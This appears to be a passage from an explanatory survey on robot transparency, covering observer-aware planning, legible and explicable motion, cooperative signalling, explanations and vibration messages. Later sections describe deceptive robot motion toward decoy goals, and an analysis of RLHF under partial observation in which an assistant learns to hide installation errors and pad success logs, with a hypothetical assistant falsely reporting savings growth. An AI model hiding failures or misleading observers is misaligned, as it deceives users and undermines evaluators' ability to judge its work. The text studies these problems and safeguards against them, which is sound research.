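|---|---|
| Legible | Close to certainty about the true type |
| Explicable | Low probability that the agent is acting at random |
| Showing an ability | High probability of the type "capable" |
| Conveying a false goal | High probability of a false type |
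| Hiding a goal | Probability spread evenly over the types |

Explicable behaviour fits what the observer expects. Its row in the table adds an agent that moves at random to the candidates in the formula for legible motion. In a maze with two goals, the most legible route swings well away from the wrong goal, but it makes the agent look more random. When Miura and Zilberstein added a penalty for looking random, the agent took a smaller detour. The penalty also prevents pointless repetition. Without it, an agent demonstrating that it can handle an awkwardly shaped block may keep picking the block up and putting it down.

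A robot rewarded only for what the observer believes can behave absurdly. In the crossing problem, the best way for the car to show that it is aware of the pedestrian is to brake immediately and keep braking until it stops, however far away the crossing is.

These problems are hard to solve exactly. Standard methods assume that a state has the same value however the agent reached it, but here its value depends on what the observer has seen along the way. Miura and Zilberstein prove that with a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve such a problem with a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods may take time that grows exponentially with its size. In the paper's tests, an exact search limited to 60 minutes and two gigabytes of memory failed on some versions of the maze and the crossing. A method based on random simulations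 improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. No people took part, so the improvement was in the observer's calculated belief.

In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) reduce the computation by dividing the possible beliefs into a regular grid. One of their two algorithms updates the whole grid, while the other concentrates on the more promising parts.

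The framework is still much simpler than a full model of two agents reasoning about each other, because it assumes that the robot knows how the observer updates their belief, that both of them see everything that happens, and that the observer only watches. The last assumption is odd for a pedestrian crossing, and Miura and Zilberstein admit that it is not strictly true there. Their pedestrian walks on in the same way whatever the car does, so the pedestrian's understanding of the car matters in the model only because the designer put it in the reward.

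### Informing people because it helps

The robot needs no separate reward for belief if its planner includes what the person will do with the information. Suppose the pedestrian steps out straight away if they are at least 90% sure that the car will stop, and otherwise hesitates, which delays them by four seconds and the car by another two. The total delay is now seven seconds for late braking and 2.5 for early braking. A car that minimises everyone's total delay therefore brakes early for this pedestrian, but brakes late if the only onlooker is sitting on a bench.

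*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for the case where the person has the information. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters θ. The human gains from teaching and the robot from learning, although neither is rewarded for the teaching itself. Cakmak and Lopes instead make efficient learning the objective.

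One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The human acts first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.53 slightly prefers paperclips and, acting as if alone, would make two, worth 1.06. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.06 in the first step, and the combined total rises by 2.24.

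The human should make one of each item when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Outside that range, the robot does better making only one kind of item, and the human's ordinary choice already shows it which kind. A demonstrator who always acts optimally in isolation, as standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes, can therefore be a worse teacher than one who deliberately gives up a little reward.

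The same reasoning applies if the robot has the private information, as it does in most transparency problems. The robot then stops behaving informatively when doing so no longer helps, and nobody has to choose λ. But the designer needs a good model of how people act on their beliefs as well as how they form them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that their game reduces to a single-agent problem, which is much easier than most games with hidden information but can still be very hard. The solution also assumes that the two players agreed on a strategy beforehand. A robot that doesn't know that one paperclip and one staple are a signal may misread them.

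### Meeting expectations, correcting them or sending a signal

A robot whose best plan looks strange can do what the person expects instead, or it can explain itself to change what the person expects. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, discuss both as alternatives to making the plan more legible. They treat an explanation as a way to reconcile the person's model of the robot with the robot's own model.

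Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward in ten minutes by a back corridor, but the nurses expect it to use the main corridor, which would take 14 minutes because of building work they don't know about. The robot can take the route they expect, which adds four minutes to each trip, or it can spend one minute telling them about the building work and then use the back corridor. Explaining saves three minutes on a single trip. Over ten trips it saves 39 minutes, because the nurses need the explanation only once.

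Meeting expectations can also work against transparency. A robot that keeps using the main corridor confirms the nurses' false belief that the corridor is the quickest route. Their predictions are right only while the robot acts to fit them. Similarly, if a cautious car drives like a pushy one because its passenger expects it to, someone watching will predict its behaviour wrongly once it stops imitating.

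Explanations depend on a shared vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to another doctor, and that many learned systems use internal representations with no direct translation into human terms. The hospital robot can say "building work", but if a neural network avoids the main corridor for some learned reason, there may be no comparable phrase for that reason.

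The third alternative is to add a signal with an agreed meaning. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a planner that decides when a wheeled robot should send one. The robot and a person are about to cross paths at right angles. The person wears a small vibrating device. Three short pulses mean the robot will give way, and one long vibration means it won't.

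The planner scores the robot's progress, the person's effort and the risk of collision, and subtracts a fixed amount for each message so that the robot doesn't pester people. It has no reward for belief. It predicts how the person will move if they think the robot will give way and if they think it won't, and weights the two predictions by the person's estimated belief. That belief depends on the robot's motion, through a Boltzmann formula, and on the latest message, whose influence fades. With two possible intentions and no evidence from motion, the probability that the person gives to the announced intention t seconds after the message is

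(A e^(−t/M) + 1) / (A e^(−t/M) + 2)

where A sets the strength of the message and M how long it lasts. With made-up values of A = 8 and M = 2, the probability is 0.90 at first, 0.80 after two seconds and 0.58 after six. In simulation, the robot sent a message only when it was unclear who would reach the crossing point first.

Twelve people then crossed paths with a real robot under three conditions. In one, the robot could use both motion and messages. In another, it planned its motion with the same model of the person but sent no messages. In the third, it only avoided collisions. Participants did 20 crossings in each condition. The first ten were for practice, and the researchers revealed the robot's intention after each one.

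| Measure | Motion and messages | Motion only | Collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in front when the robot meant to give way | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Passed in front when it did not | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Planned motion made the robot slow down earlier, which helped people see that it was giving way. It didn't help them see when the robot was not going to give way, which is more dangerous to misread. Messages made both intentions clear. In the motion-only condition, timid participants kept so far back that the robot sometimes had no reason to slow down for them, so they never saw evidence that it would have given way.

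The study is small, and everyone learned the vibration patterns beforehand, which a visitor to a building would not have done. It also had no condition that paired messages with ordinary collision avoidance, so it doesn't show how much the planned motion added once people could feel the messages. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (2024), Miura and Zilberstein brought the same combination of planned motion and explicit messages into their own framework, with a planner that chooses actions and messages together.

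*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, argues that engineers should design a robot's behaviour as usual and use a separate layer to make it easier to understand, with little rewriting of the behaviour itself. The thesis applies this to robots that express emotion, help a person steer them, or summarise recordings of their failures for a supervisor. In the first two cases, the designer can adjust the balance between transparency and performance.

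A separate layer would save a lot of work, because most engineers lack both the time and the expertise to build an observer model for each new behaviour. It suits the vibrating device well, since a message can accompany almost any motion. It is less suited to early braking, because whether the car should brake early depends on both the traffic and the pedestrian's belief, and a layer that can only adjust a finished plan may miss the best compromise.

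### Making a false goal legible

All these methods need a model of what people will conclude, and a robot can use the same model to mislead them. If a designer replaces θ* in the objective with a false value, without changing the rest of the calculation, the robot looks for the behaviour that best supports that false value.

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the formula for legible motion to mislead the observer. The robot picks a decoy goal and maximises the probability that an observer will assign to it during the movement. In the earlier example with one goal on each side, a robot going left made its route 4% longer by leaning out to the left to exaggerate its direction. If the robot were going right and used the same start to deceive, its route would be 62% longer because it would have to come back. An opponent in a game may still accept the longer route.

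With a different objective, the robot can instead switch between conveying one goal and the other, or keep both looking equally likely for as long as possible. When the researchers asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a moving dot, 67% of the paths exaggerated towards the wrong goal, 14% switched and about 5% stayed ambiguous. A further 7% went to the wrong goal without exaggeration. In an online comparison with 313 people, exaggeration also fooled viewers most often. Surprisingly, many people who saw the ambiguous path were confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was going straight up the middle.

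The method also worked on a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Viewers who saw the arm turn back towards the real target often gave this an innocent explanation, such as that the arm needed to get the right angle. Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. Seven people thought the robot had deceived them intentionally, two attributed the deception to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way.

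After the deception, people rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. Some explained that it had kept to the rules, but they now knew it could trick them. The sample is too small to say much about whether trust drops more when people think the deception was deliberate. If it does, a robot that misleads people subtly may lose little trust, because many of them will mistake the deception for clumsiness.

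Repeated deception is harder, because if the robot always exaggerates towards the wrong goal, people can learn to choose the other one. In a six-round experiment with 51 people, this strategy fooled everyone at first but was much less effective by the last round. The robot was more successful when it deceived people in the first round and then chose at random each time between conveying the true goal and the false one. An ideal observer who knew this would ignore the motion, because it is equally likely to point to either goal. The participants kept believing it, apparently because it sometimes conveyed the true goal.

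Deceptive movement can have a benign purpose. It is a normal part of many sports, and Dragan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rehabilitation robot tricked patients into exerting more force. But a designer who allows a robot to mislead people for their own good has to decide what is good for them, and a patient who finds out may stop believing the robot's other feedback.

### When approval replaces accuracy

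A system can learn to mislead people even if nobody gives it a false target. Huang's planner gains only when the observer's belief moves towards θ*, whereas many training methods reward a system for how good its behaviour seems to a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximise that function.

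Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the people see only part of what the system did. They assume that a person who sees observations o forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of events s, then judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief. If what the person sees depends only on what happened, standard RLHF trains the system to maximise

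G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here G(s′) is the true value of each sequence the person considers possible, and o is what they see when s happens. The system learns to produce events that look valuable to the person, whatever their true value G(s) is.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. To illustrate the incentive with made-up numbers, suppose a successful installation scores 5 and a failed one scores −5. Hiding an error lowers the score by 1 because it makes the problem harder to fix, and printing a long log to prove success also lowers it by 1. A user who sees neither an error nor a log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure.

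| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the user's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, prints nothing | 5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.8 |
| Succeeds, prints a long log | 4 | 4 |
| Fails, shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails, hides the error | −6 | 2.8 |

Training on the last column teaches the assistant to hide failures and to print long logs after successes. If half of its installations fail, this policy is worth −1 on average but appears to be worth 3.4. An honest assistant that prints nothing after a success would be worth 0 but appear to be worth −1.1.

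Lang and colleagues call the hidden failures "deceptive inflation", because they lead the person to overestimate the result. They call the unnecessary logs "overjustification", because the assistant accepts a worse result to look good. They prove that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, any policy that is best by G_obs but not by the true value must do at least one of the two, compared with the truly best policy.

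The proof relies on the person being wrong about how the system behaves. A user who knew that the assistant always hides failures and logs successes would read silence as failure and rate it at −6. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average, but they consider this unrealistic. Suspicion alone offers limited protection. In the made-up example, hiding an error still gets a better rating than showing it unless the user thinks a silent installation has less than about a 9% chance of having worked.

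This can happen when a system simply repeats what people rated highly. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, or even represent what the user believes. The problem can also arise with robots, and Lang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which human evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. They also cite two studies from 2024 as detailed evidence that training on the judgements of people with limited information or time can produce deceptive behaviour.

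The results matter for transparency because many robot studies measure trust, perceived competence or how well people feel they understand the robot. These measures are reasonable, but a robot trained to raise them would have the same incentive as the assistant. Keeping θ* in the score removes that incentive only for the facts that θ describes. A one-sided selection of genuine clips can still mislead people, and a score that omits the facts they get wrong will not penalise that selection.

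### Safeguards and their limits

Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deception can also measure it. Before moving, it can calculate the probability that an observer would assign to its real goal at each moment and avoid motions that would make this probability misleadingly low. This is an easy way to catch accidental deception, but it works only as well as the robot's model of the observer, and it does not restrain a designer who wants the robot to deceive.

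Miura and Zilberstein refer to research on goal recognition design, which alters an environment so that an agent cannot hide its goal for long, even if it tries to. In a warehouse, for instance, a barrier near the entrance could force robots bound for different exits to separate early. The designer needs a list of the possible goals and control over the environment, so the method is of little use on a public road.

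An observer can also compare a robot's messages with its movements. In the model used by Che and colleagues, a person at first believes a robot that announces it will go first, but changes their mind as they watch it slow down. This protects people only if they can see the contradiction in time. Someone who steps out because the robot falsely promised to give way may see its real intention too late.

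For RLHF, Lang and colleagues propose modelling what the evaluator can see. Given the belief function B, the algorithm can treat a rating as a judgement about several possible events instead of the one that occurred. This improved performance in their small experiments, and they prove that in some cases the feedback then determines the true values up to a constant. In other cases, different values fit the same feedback. The user's rating of 2.8 for a silent installation, for example, fits a success worth 5 and a hidden failure worth −6, but also a success worth 2 and a hidden failure worth 6. Unless other comparisons rule out the second pair, the algorithm could infer that the user likes hidden failures. The method also requires B to be known in advance, just as Huang's planner requires its observer model.

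Evaluators could do better if they could ask the system what it knows about the parts they can't see. Lang and colleagues say that getting truthful answers to such questions is an unsolved problem, and their analysis leaves out systems that report on their own results. For example, an assistant that manages someone's savings could claim that they are growing whether or not they are.

Sreedharan and colleagues argue that designers should build systems that understand people's mental models without exploiting them, and that people would be more guarded if they realized a seemingly simple tool was modelling them. Telling people this would help, but it relies on them recognising deception. In the bottle game, five of the 12 players lost to a robot that planned its motion to mislead them, and afterwards still thought it had not misled them on purpose.
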